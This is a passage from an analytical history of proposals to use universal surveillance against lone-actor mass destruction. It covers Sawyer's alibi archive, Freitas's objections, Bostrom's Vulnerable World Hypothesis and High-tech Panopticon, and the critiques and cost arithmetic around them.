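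Paatsch also worried about who would do the watching. The United States was best placed to do it, and he saw no reciprocity in that. If the National Security Agency could break into any company's private network to look for weapons, it could also find out about a European firm's new computer. Investors might stop paying for research if they thought the agency had an unofficial first claim on the results. Part of this fear proved justified in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents that included an NSA training presentation using Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, as an example of a private network to target. American officials denied stealing trade secrets to benefit American companies.

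Another reply came from someone posting as Extropian Agro Forestry Ventures, who feared that one nation or a group of large companies would control what the surveillance collected. The writer hoped that a self-aware artificial intelligence would eventually oversee everybody and counter their destructive acts. Osborn (2002), in *Another Hypothesis, Continued*, objected that such proposals assume the machines won't be part of the problem. He added that the machines were perhaps two decades away and the threat was much closer.

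Osborn thought most of the replies had missed his question, which was what else American leaders could do if Schneiker was right. He did not think the United Nations could police the world. He thought an aggressive American campaign through the UN might root out terrorists everywhere, but he expected it to end in a single world state, which he disliked as an anarchist who believed in markets.

According to Osborn, Schneiker had disliked it too and had proposed a system without a state. Insurance companies would charge enormous premiums to anyone who kept a nuclear bomb in his garage, and would refuse to insure people who did not allow reasonable inspections. They would hire detectives to look for dangers that customers had not declared, and reward freelancers who found them. Penalties that offenders had agreed to in their contracts would fund the rewards. Osborn thought competition would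 keep the companies honest, while a state with a monopoly always raises the question "who guards the guards?"

The scheme has a serious financial flaw, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion, and a customer's bomb has one chance in 10,000 of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but the insurer's own expected loss is only $1 million, so it has no commercial reason to spend more than that on inspections. Congress capped the liability of nuclear power companies in 1957 partly because private insurers would not cover a very large accident. If a disaster ended civilization, nobody would be left to file a claim, just as nobody in Bostrom's essay could collect on a bet.

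Schneiker's insurers would also need some way to deal with people who buy no insurance, since someone who intends to kill everyone would not care about being uninsured. If the companies could inspect that person's garage anyway, they would have the power that libertarians wanted to take away from the state.

### The alibi archive

Two months before this thread, the science fiction writer Robert Sawyer had raised the same fear with a much larger audience in *Privacy*, an essay for the Canadian magazine *Maclean's* (Sawyer, 2002). He proposed that everyone carry an implant that sends their location to a central "alibi archive". Later versions would add their pulse and a continuous film of what they did. Normally only the owner could open the record, but the police could open it with a court order or if the owner disappeared. Computers could then identify who had been standing next to a robbery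 victim at 9:04 p.m. Sawyer expected the implants to start as a consumer product and perhaps become compulsory.

Sawyer's scheme differs from Brin's open city in that neighbours cannot view one another's recordings and citizens cannot view the government's. It relies on courts to keep the police out. Sawyer thought honest people had little to fear from this arrangement, and wrote that the only reasons to want privacy were shame about harmless acts and the wish to get away with harmful ones. A note to the essay describes it as deliberately provocative and adds that he does not hold all of its opinions. Bruce Schneier remembered the essay's opening for years, but wrote in *Robert Sawyer's Alibis* that he disagreed with most of it.

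Sawyer ended with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of other civilizations in a universe that seems to have room for many. He wrote that one "chillingly likely possibility" is that technology eventually lets a single lunatic destroy a planet. In this scenario, other civilizations may have died because someone worked unobserved in a private laboratory.

The silence has many other possible explanations, including that life is extremely rare. It also complicates the case for surveillance, because if watching everyone saved civilizations, some should have tried it, survived and perhaps become visible. Sawyer has to assume either that surveillance does not work or that almost no civilizations thought of it in time.

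### Freitas on suicide, intentions and tyranny

Freitas discussed the alibi archive in "What Price Freedom?", a 2006 essay for a task force on the effects of molecular manufacturing. He argued that records do not deter suicidal attackers. In the usual account of deterrence, a person refrains from a crime if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the punishment, outweighs what he hopes to gain. A perfect archive raises the chance of being caught to 100 percent, but an attacker who intends to die expects no punishment, so the product is still zero.

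On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and on a bus. Cameras had filmed the men travelling there together, and the police were able to identify them within days. The recordings helped establish who had carried out the attack and who might have helped, but they did not prevent it. Sawyer had imagined a computer that detects when a neighbour buys materials for a pipe bomb and books a one-way flight to Tahiti. Suicide bombers don't plan to escape, so such a computer could not rely on a flight booking to identify them.

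To stop such a person, someone has to know what he intends before he acts. Freitas objected that a tool for reading intentions would be just as useful to a tyrant. It would expose a man who planned to blow up a train, but it would also have exposed Claus von Stauffenberg, the German colonel who carried a bomb into Hitler's headquarters in July 1944. Both men secretly planned to kill. They differed in whether the killing was justified, and whoever controlled the tool would make that judgment. Giving everyone access to the tool would have done little for Stauffenberg because, as Fabulich had argued in 2000, information is of little use without force.

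Freitas concluded that society may have to accept some terrorism to keep resistance possible, unless extinction is at stake. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Tim May's figure of 100 million people killed by governments in the twentieth century averages roughly a million a year, equivalent to more than 300 such attacks. If the ability to resist prevents even a small part of that killing, it justifies accepting a great deal of ordinary terrorism. But Freitas's argument requires that secret resistance prevents tyranny, and its record is mixed. Stauffenberg's bomb failed, for example, and Hitler's government executed him and many others.

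About 6.5 billion people were alive in 2006, so a one in 6,500 risk each year that a lone destroyer would kill everybody amounts to an average of a million deaths a year. That equals May's average for governments, even without counting future generations. Nobody in 2006 knew whether the risk was higher or lower, but Freitas's own 2000 paper gave some reason to think that people could detect gray goo in time.

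A government that wants to read minds would have good reason to claim that extinction is at stake. The public might be unable to check the claim, because evidence about a new weapon is often secret and publishing it could help someone build one. Freitas's exception is hard to reject, but it gives officials the power he feared based on an estimate of the risk that they would largely control.

### The Lifeboat Foundation's smart dust

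At about this time, the Lifeboat Foundation, a private organisation that collects plans for surviving catastrophes, turned the argument into a programme. In *SecurityPreserver*, van Nedervelde proposed detecting attacks before anyone could finish planning them. He headed the foundation's "Informational Transparency Division" and had invented a video system that lets a guard see through a building's walls on a screen. The programme quotes Sawyer's passage about the lone destroyer and cites Brin, so in this case the influence is documented. The foundation's *Advisory Board* also lists Sawyer as a member.

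The main tool was to be "smart dust", tiny computers with sensors and radios. Researchers at Berkeley had been working since the 1990s on a version the size of a grain of sand. Van Nedervelde imagined quintillions of much smaller ones, able to see, hear and detect chemicals. One quintillion would be about 6,700 for every square metre of land. If each sent one bit per second, they would produce 125 million gigabytes a second, so Fabulich's question about who could analyse it all would apply on a far larger scale. Nothing of this kind exists, and the company that grew out of the Berkeley work sold wireless sensors to factories.

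Unlike Sawyer, Van Nedervelde wanted governments and citizens to watch each other. Governments would have their own dust, and citizens would run several independent systems, including an open-source one called the People's P2P Panopticon. He called this "Multi-laterally Assured Pervasive Permanent Sur-/Sous-veillance" and hoped it would replace the nuclear threat of mutual assured destruction. Damien Sullivan had made nearly the same pun in 1998 with "Mutual Assured Surveillance", but there is no evidence that Van Nedervelde took it from him.

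He conceded that people would keep only "the privacy of their own thoughts", and he expected almost everyone to loathe the system. They would accept it "kicking and screaming", if at all, and only if it was truly reciprocal. In the United States it might require a constitutional amendment. He predicted that politicians would probably turn to it only after every alternative had failed, which could be too late to prevent a disaster that nobody survives.

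Reciprocal surveillance could also help expose an attacker who works for the government, a point Van Nedervelde might have stressed more. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's laboratory for defence against biological weapons, though a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove it. If the FBI was right, a network that monitored the public but exempted the people responsible for defence would not have been watching him.

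But opening that laboratory to public view would also have shown the world how to prepare anthrax. Independent inspectors sworn to secrecy could watch it instead, as inspectors already do at nuclear plants, but this would give up the principle that everyone can see everything.

Van Nedervelde devoted more attention to people who block the dust. They could filter the air of a building, destroy the particles over an entire country, or communicate directly from brain to computer so that no sensor could read a keyboard. He thought such blocking would be easy to notice, but asked whether anyone would act against it. If nobody did, ordinary people would be completely exposed while a dictatorship worked on whatever it liked, which he called "the worst of all worlds". In 1997, Wei Dai had predicted much the same for the rich and the poor within a single country. Preventing this outcome among states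 would require someone to be willing to attack a nuclear power for removing the dust from its air.

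## Bostrom's 2019 proposal for preventive policing

Nineteen years after his contest essay, Nick Bostrom returned to surveillance as a protection against mass destruction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he argued that a future invention might make mass destruction so easy that governments would have to watch everyone and stop attackers before they acted. The journal *Global Policy* published the paper in November 2019, a year after a draft began to circulate. Bostrom considered it an open question whether such an invention is coming, but thought it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not.

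### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. People cannot put a ball back in the urn, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

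Bostrom's main example is a world of "easy nukes". On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, instead of plutonium or enriched uranium.

Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without explaining why, and each explanation would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students would have guessed at the reason until some got it right. The police could have confiscated glass and batteries, but broken glass would have lain about for years. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost and that the survivors would have lived with informers, police raids on their homes and continuous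 monitoring, an outcome he calls the optimistic scenario.

Bostrom generalises the story into the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for the present world, in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people have a wide variety of motives. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to identify disasters bad enough to justify drastic measures.

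Surveillance matters most for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who would destroy civilization, even at great cost to themselves, will very probably do it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". Their motives might include hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen.

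The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still leave the world vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom thinks the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same five people could release a germ that killed billions, the world would count as vulnerable, because a single release could devastate civilization. If nuclear bombs were easy to make, no single person could devastate civilization, but hundreds of people acting separately could do so by each destroying a city.

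Other vulnerabilities come from governments with reasons to strike first, from millions of small harms such as pollution, and from accidents. Watching private citizens does little to stop a government from starting a war, so Bostrom pairs preventive policing with much stronger global governance. A Type-1 threat may require both, since an attacker could work in any country that refused to monitor its people. Bostrom compares such a country, even one that refused because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

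### Why punishment would not be enough

Bostrom considers several milder responses and finds that none is a general solution. Censorship can delay the spread of a dangerous idea, but someone else may rediscover it. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for glass, which is too common to restrict. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual for much the same reason that Freitas gave about suicide bombers, so the authorities would have to stop such people before they completed an attack.

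Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. Suppose each of them makes one attempt with a weapon that can kill everybody. If the authorities stopped an average of 7,999 of these attempts, or 99.9875 percent, there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, they could let through an average of only one attempt in 800,000.

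The authorities could miss more bombers if the weapon were weaker. If each bomb killed a million people, 1,200 bombs would kill 15 percent of humanity. Stopping just over 85 percent of the 8,000 bombers would keep the death toll below Bostrom's threshold, though more than a billion people could still die.

Another possible response is to reduce the number of people who want mass destruction, but Bostrom estimates that halving this number would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require, so he assumes the number is about as likely to fall between one and ten as between ten and a hundred, and so on. The range from one to 8,000 covers about 3.9 powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers removes 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8 percent of the range.

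The same arithmetic applies to police work, although Bostrom does not make this point. If the police stop 99 percent of the 8,000 attackers, 80 remain. That removes two of the 3.9 powers of ten, and so only about half the risk. A very good surveillance system might therefore have most of the drawbacks of a nearly perfect one while giving half the protection.

### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what intensive surveillance could look like, Bostrom describes a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. It works in five steps:

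1. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras pointing in several directions and microphones. People may take it off only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles.
2. The tag encrypts its video and sound and uploads them continuously.
3. Artificial intelligence classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects.
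4. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the pictures and sound to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens.
5. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police may arrest a wearer who ignores repeated warnings.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other ways a government could use the system. The system would blur intimate body parts, and it could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Software and human supervisors would watch the officers to prevent abuse. Bostrom gives the wearers no way to watch the officers, although in his 2000 essay the public could watch the people who ran the network.

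Bostrom acknowledges that the system's success would depend on how long an attack takes, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activities. If a bomb takes an afternoon to build, the police have time to arrive, but a plotter with only one wire left to connect may connect it as soon as he hears an officer ask what he is making.

False alarms are another problem. The following calculation uses invented error rates and assumes that 8,000 people each make one attempt over a year.

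| False-alarm calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Real plots per day | about 22 |
| Real plots the software misses per year, if it catches 99.99 percent | 0.8 |
| Innocent people flagged per day, if it flags one wearer in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| False alarms for each real one | about 36,000 |
| Officers on duty per day, at ten minutes an alert and eight hours a shift | about 17,000 |

The staff would be affordable, since New York City alone has about twice as many police officers. An ordinary person would hear from an officer about once every 27 years. But an officer who checks 48 alerts a day would see a real plot only about once every 760 working days, and it is hard to stay alert for something that rare. If officers wrongly dismissed even 1 percent of the real plots, 80 attackers a year would get through. The system therefore protects people only if the officers are as reliable as the software.

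In note 43 of the paper, Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of this work. The system would hide the identity of the person in the footage and send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. If at least 10 percent of them thought it needed investigation, the authorities would receive the version that shows who the person is. If citizens vote independently and each has a 20 percent chance of recognising a real plot, the panel will refer it about 99.8 percent of the time. If each also has a 5 percent chance of suspecting an innocent person, the panel will refer about 3 percent of the innocent people it reviews. With 800,000 alerts a day, the average person on Earth would serve on a panel about once every 100 days.

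The panel would make it harder for officials to invent suspicions, but it would still let through about 19 of the 8,000 plots. Citizens also cannot identify the forbidden preparations unless somebody tells them what to look for, and that might teach them how to make the weapon. Szilard would have recognised this problem, but it matters less if the method is already public, which is the case Bostrom mainly has in mind.

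Bostrom admits that encryption and anonymity make the future of online surveillance harder to predict. But encryption would give people little protection in his Panopticon, because the authorities could see what people typed and what appeared on their screens without cracking any ciphers. Brin made the same argument about cameras over keyboards. Mark replied in 1998 that filming people typing would cost too much, but this objection fails against a compulsory tag, because everyone would already be carrying a camera when they typed.

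The paper's reference list does not include Brin, whose book had come out 21 years earlier, but this is not evidence that Bostrom hadn't read him. The list does include Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Andy Greenberg's history of the cypherpunks, which Bostrom cites on the difficulty of keeping scientific secrets when people can publish anonymously.

### What $140 a year means

Bostrom wrote that if the system came to cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. He did not say whether he meant nominal GDP, which converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, or GDP at purchasing-power parity, which gives a larger total because it allows for lower prices in poor countries.

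In 2019 the world had about 7.7 billion people, so the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 percent of nominal world GDP (about $88 trillion) but 0.8 percent of GDP at purchasing-power parity (about $135 trillion). By 2025, covering 8.2 billion people would have cost about $1.15 trillion. This was just under 1 percent of nominal GDP, which had risen to about $117 trillion, and less than 0.6 percent at purchasing-power parity. Bostrom's claim was therefore true by one measure when he published it and is now true by both, though only narrowly in nominal terms. Nominal GDP is the better guide to the cost of chips and computers, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing-power parity is better for officers' wages.

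The cost as a share of output varies widely between countries. Where output per person is below $500 a year, as in Afghanistan, the system would cost more than a quarter of total output. Rich countries would have to pay for the system in poor ones, because an attacker could move to any country without tags.

The $140 was also a target price, not an estimate of what the system would cost. It allows about 1.6 cents for each hour of the year. In 2025, analysing an hour of video from one camera cost ten cents, so the analysis alone would have cost about $876 a year for each person, more than six times the target. But such prices have been falling fast, and the software could ignore people who are asleep, so the target may not be far off.

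Bostrom thought that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even if nobody ever tried to destroy the world, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes. This is believable for the United States, which spends roughly $300 billion a year, or about $900 per person, on police, courts and prisons. The savings would be small in a country that spends very little on them.

### Building it before anyone needs it

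Bostrom argues that a government that waits for a dangerous invention to appear could have only hours or days to respond. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it to kill millions. The Panopticon would take many years to build, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He quotes Julian Sanchez, a writer at the libertarian Cato Institute, who imagined compulsory cameras in homes that the police could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez wrote that the police might respect the law for years, but the cameras would remain if worse people came to power. Bostrom agrees that building such a system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism," is risky even if nobody intends to abuse it. Structured transparency, which would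 require several independent parties to consent before anyone could see the information, might reduce the risk.

Bostrom also argues that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might make tyranny less likely by forestalling a worse project begun in a panic. That could happen, since Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. But a government that inherits a surveillance system could use it even sooner, and it can manufacture a panic.

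Bostrom lists other risks. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and people with unpopular beliefs or habits could be unable to hide them from an intolerant majority. People who think that everything they do is recorded might become bland and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also lists possible benefits, such as less crime, more trust and fewer wars, and offers "no judgment about the overall balance". He says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

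The argument supports a narrow power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly opposes. But the tag records everything, so only rules and officials would keep the police from using it against acts that many people accept. Bostrom also says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be satisfactory for one dominant superpower to impose the system on everyone else, which would leave most of humanity with no say in those rules.

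### How many people want mass destruction?

Critics have asked whether the apocalyptic residual is large or competent enough to justify Bostrom's proposal. In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, Brewer (2022) distinguishes terrorists who use violence to get something, and with whom a government might negotiate, from people who want destruction for its own sake. She expects the second group to be much smaller and, other things being equal, less capable. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports her claim about capability. Bostrom cites the cult as a group that sought weapons of mass destruction and would probably have used them. It had thousands of members and a lot of money, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people.

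Bostrom gives no source for his figure of one in a million. American mass shootings offer a rough comparison, because guns are easy to buy in the United States. Since 1966, about 200 people there have carried out public shootings that killed at least four people. That is three or four attackers a year, or about one for every 80 million inhabitants. The same rate worldwide would give about 100 a year. Most of these killers hated particular people or places and may not have wanted to kill everyone, so the number who would try to do so could be lower. But if 100 people a year tried to use a weapon that could kill everybody, the authorities would have to stop more than 99 percent of them. Having fewer attackers would help, but ordinary policing would still be inadequate against such a weapon.

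It is much less clear that such a weapon will exist. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to the draft, Hanson (2018) wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing that individuals or small groups can do more and more damage. He quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, had looked at an index of how many people different weapons can kill. An AK-47 rifle and a nuclear bomb could kill about the same number of people per dollar, and he found no strong trend in the damage that small groups could do.

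Kelly probably overstated his case. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing 149 other people. An arsonist in a crowded Roman theatre might have killed as many, but he could not have been sure of it. Still, nothing in the record looks like a steady trend towards one person killing millions.

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a discovery that nobody has made, so a flat trend is only weak evidence against it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary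 flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so the first chemist to make a little oxygen and a hot spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen had not done the detailed calculations. The example shows how a simple way to destroy a world could stay hidden until somebody understood the chemistry, but not that one exists on Earth.

Hanson also warned against designing policy around extreme cases, because more government would prevent some unlikely disasters and cause others, and it is very hard to weigh one kind against the other. He thought Bostrom was wrong to say almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government. Bostrom said that people already understood them, but Hanson wanted researchers to look for new drawbacks as seriously as Bostrom looked for new benefits.

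### Could defences arrive in time?

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* that more inventions may be the best protection against dangerous ones, because dangerous technologies usually have several possible antidotes. Better vaccines, masks and immune systems could defeat an engineered germ. People could live in blast-resistant buildings or far apart, as Eugen Leitl had suggested to the Extropians in 2002.

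Tabarrok argues that if every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, people should draw many balls at once and quickly. Drawing several together raises the chance that the antidote comes out no later than the danger, and drawing faster shortens the wait if it comes later. In an invented example, a weapon appears in year 10 and its antidote in year 20, and each year between them carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. The chance of surviving the gap is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance rises to 59 percent.

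This works only if an antidote exists, and Tabarrok assumes one does mainly because harmless inventions vastly outnumber black balls. The number of harmless inventions matters less than whether any of them works against the particular weapon. After 80 years of research, no country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Defences can also be delayed for reasons that have little to do with research. Scientists designed a covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic code in January 2020, but most of the world waited more than a year for a dose. In the world of easy bombs, a defence that came five years late would be useless.

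The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković would rather identify "black ball" technologies before anyone invents them. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, much as strategy games show which inventions lead to which. He says a good car mechanic can tell which parts are likely to fail without knowing every part in detail. But the mechanic learned this by seeing many cars break down, and nobody has seen a civilization destroy itself with its own invention. A map that marked the most dangerous technologies would also be very useful to an attacker, so its makers would have to keep the most important parts secret.

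Bostrom partly agrees with both critics. He wants inventors to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, and he recommends better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better air filters. He also suggests that a few closely watched companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a private DNA synthesis machine. But he denies that these measures would cover every case.

### The watching state as the catastrophe

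The most serious danger is that a government able to stop every attacker could also suppress all opposition. Tabarrok points out that governments and conquerors have come closer than anyone else to killing 15 percent of humanity. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the people then alive, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's population. He expects a world government with Bostrom's powers to crush dissent, blame its failures on scapegoats and hold back any invention that might create rivals. It would also have good reason to look for black balls itself, because it would want weapons that nobody else had.

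Tabarrok overstates his case in places. He says the Panopticon sends armed police to imprison or kill anyone who seems dangerous, whereas Bostrom's officer usually starts by asking a question. He also says Bostrom offers no way to keep the government loyal to its purpose, although Bostrom proposes supervising the officers and dividing control of the information. But Tabarrok's main point still holds, because those safeguards depend on people whom the government could replace. The historical record is also one-sided in his favor. No individual has ever had a weapon that could kill millions, while many governments have had that power and some have used it.

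Surveillance might also create more attackers. Ćirković calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. If oppression doubled the apocalyptic residual, twice as many attackers would get past the same surveillance system. A novel is poor evidence for how often this happens, and Ćirković says the idea needs more research. People who resent a government also usually want to overthrow it rather than kill everybody.

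In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) go further and attack the way Bostrom frames the problem. They call his hypothesis the most dramatic sign of where an uncritical acceptance of security thinking may lead, and they fear that a "global security elite" would protect its own interests in the name of humanity. Ćirković replies that they misunderstand Bostrom, who scales his measures to the threat and considers the Panopticon necessary only if the world is unlucky enough. Ćirković reads Bostrom's paper fairly, but Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. The possibility of a black ball never goes away, so emergency powers justified by it could last forever, whereas wartime powers can end with the war.

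Governments are already moving in this direction, though not for Bostrom's reasons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, describe the spread of face recognition and predictive policing as a major increase in what states can know about people and do to them. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, uses the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy for catastrophe will do more harm than good.

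A simple inequality shows what the argument turns on. Let v be the chance that a Type-1 technology would devastate civilization if nobody built the system, s the share of such disasters that the system would prevent, and t the amount by which it would raise the chance of a lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the system is worth building only if

v × s > t.

Suppose v is 10 percent. Even ignoring financial cost and lost privacy, a system that prevented 80 percent of the disasters would be worth it only if it raised the chance of tyranny by less than 8 percentage points. If it stopped 99 percent of attackers and so removed only about half the risk, the limit would be 5 points. Because the system has to exist before the weapon does, people would live with the added risk of tyranny even if no black ball ever appeared.

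Devastation and tyranny may not be equally bad, either. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 percent of humanity. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its population, whereas a tyranny that could intercept every plot might last indefinitely. The comparison favours the Panopticon much more if the weapon could kill everyone, since nobody would be left to recover.

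Bostrom's smaller proposals avoid most of this danger. He suggests tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories and making it easier for whistleblowers to come forward. In one footnote he considers giving tags only to people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". The list would need oversight too, because whoever controlled it could add political opponents.

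## Transparency and privacy as rival answers to Bostrom, 2019 to 2026

Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would let officials watch everybody without letting the public watch the officials. Other writers have looked for protection that requires less trust in one government. A game designer proposed on the discussion site LessWrong that everybody should watch everybody, as David Brin had wanted. Researchers in Oxford described how computers could search encrypted records and reveal only the answer. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, once thought that in a well-run society everyone should probably see everything, but he now wants privacy to be normal online.

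### Laboratory workers who watch each other

The LessWrong essay *The Transparent Society: A radical transformation that we should probably undergo* (2019) takes its proposal from Brin and its main justification from Bostrom. The author imagines that somebody discovers how to make a virus that could wipe out humanity, using common laboratory equipment. In a transparent society, biotech workers could notice that a colleague had read about the method, kept a copy, become unusually moody or gone to the laboratory at three in the morning to try it. They would need no special law, and humanity might survive even if every government had missed the danger.

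Some people expect new defences to protect everyone from new weapons. The author replies that transparency is such a defence, and doubts that anyone can secure the human body against every germ. The author also objects that Bostrom never considers whether a surveillance state might be less tyrannical if everybody had the data. This is a fair criticism of the 2019 paper, but in Bostrom's 2000 contest essay the public could watch the people doing the surveillance.

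The anthrax letters of 2001 show the promise and the difficulty of this idea. Access records showed that Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed, had spent many late hours alone in his laboratory shortly before the letters went out. A curious colleague could have asked why. Investigators made the connection only years later, and Ivins's defenders said he had been looking after laboratory animals. Scientists often work at night, so a colleague could not have learned much from the records alone.

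Having colleagues watch laboratories would take little labour. Suppose a million people work in them and each makes five late visits a year. If a colleague spent one minute looking at each visit, the work would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 full-time jobs. But a minute is enough only if the colleague can recognise the forbidden procedure, and anyone who reads the method to learn this also learns how to make the virus. Other people couldn't tell whether he was reading it to recognise the procedure or to use it. The equipment is also common in this scenario, so an attacker could work in a garage, where no colleague would see him.

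One commenter doubted that people would recognise the danger in time, and pointed out that only one attacker has to escape notice. The author answered that transparency would be "fairly reliable" against weapons that individuals can make, but conceded that this was not reliable enough and saw no better alternative. Transparency would do very little against an unforeseen accident, such as a physics experiment that destroys the planet.

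### What the author could not settle

Before anyone built such a society, the author wanted to know, among other things, whether a dominant group could enforce a single orthodoxy by punishing even the smallest deviation. The author hoped that heretics would be visible everywhere, so that people would get used to them and no crusade could silence them all. But the crusaders could see the heretics too. A commenter gave the example of Twitter mobs, whose members often use their real names when they attack someone. They act openly and get away with it because they are better organised than their victim. They also publish the names of anonymous opponents, which suggests that anonymity had been protecting those people. *Panopticon Problems*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, likewise asks whether "purists" would be a bigger problem for a transparent society than the loss of privacy.

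The author also worried about war with a secretive enemy, and compared it to a game of chess in which the enemy sees all of your pieces and you see only some of his. An open society might win anyway if trust and good information made it much richer. The author suggested using war games to find out whether being about ten times as rich would be enough. A tenfold advantage is a generous assumption, since the American economy was only two or three times as large as the Soviet one for most of the Cold War. Wealth would also matter less if the enemy had the cheap virus that transparency was supposed to stop. An open country could prove that it was not planning an attack, which might remove one reason to attack it, but a commenter pointed out that it could no longer bluff about its nuclear weapons.

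The last question was what to do about laws that nobody had meant to enforce fully. The author thought the rule against unwarranted searches showed that legislators had expected most laws to go unenforced inside the home. Politicians might repeal the worst of these laws if transparency arrived suddenly enough to alarm people, but they might never do so if it arrived one camera at a time.

If the answers turned out badly, the author recommended that people "must still try to deploy" the constrained global surveillance that Bostrom had described, rather than keep privacy, because only an idiot would bet that nothing worse than nuclear weapons was left to invent. An argument that starts from Brin's distrust of the powerful can therefore end by recommending surveillance that the powerful control.

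### Stopping halfway

The most damaging comment was a prediction that any government that tried the plan would carry it out "exactly halfway". Ordinary lives would become visible to anyone who cared to look, while people at the top kept their privacy, citing some nice-sounding reason such as national security. They would then use their advantage against anyone who organised to take it away. The commenter compared them to police officers whose body cameras stop working just when the recording could be used against them. Wei Dai had made much the same prediction in 1997.

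Another commenter replied that this was already happening without anyone planning it, and that Brin's book was about how to prevent it. A third recommended first helping the public watch officials, since officials already watched the public far more than the public watched them. The author answered that an attempt that stopped partway should be completely undone. But the people who would have to undo it are the ones who gained from stopping, and they could watch anyone who campaigned to undo it.

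Opening ministries and police stations first would best protect people from tyranny, but it would give them the least early protection from the virus. The laboratory attacker is an ordinary worker, so the reform would reach him last and leave him unobserved until then.

The author admitted that the war games might show that no country can manage without secret services, and thought this might mean dropping the idea. The commenter who predicted the halfway outcome suggested starting with a commune of volunteers. The author said a close acquaintance had tried something similar, with inconclusive results. Even a successful commune would prove little about a country, since people who dislike being watched can leave a commune.

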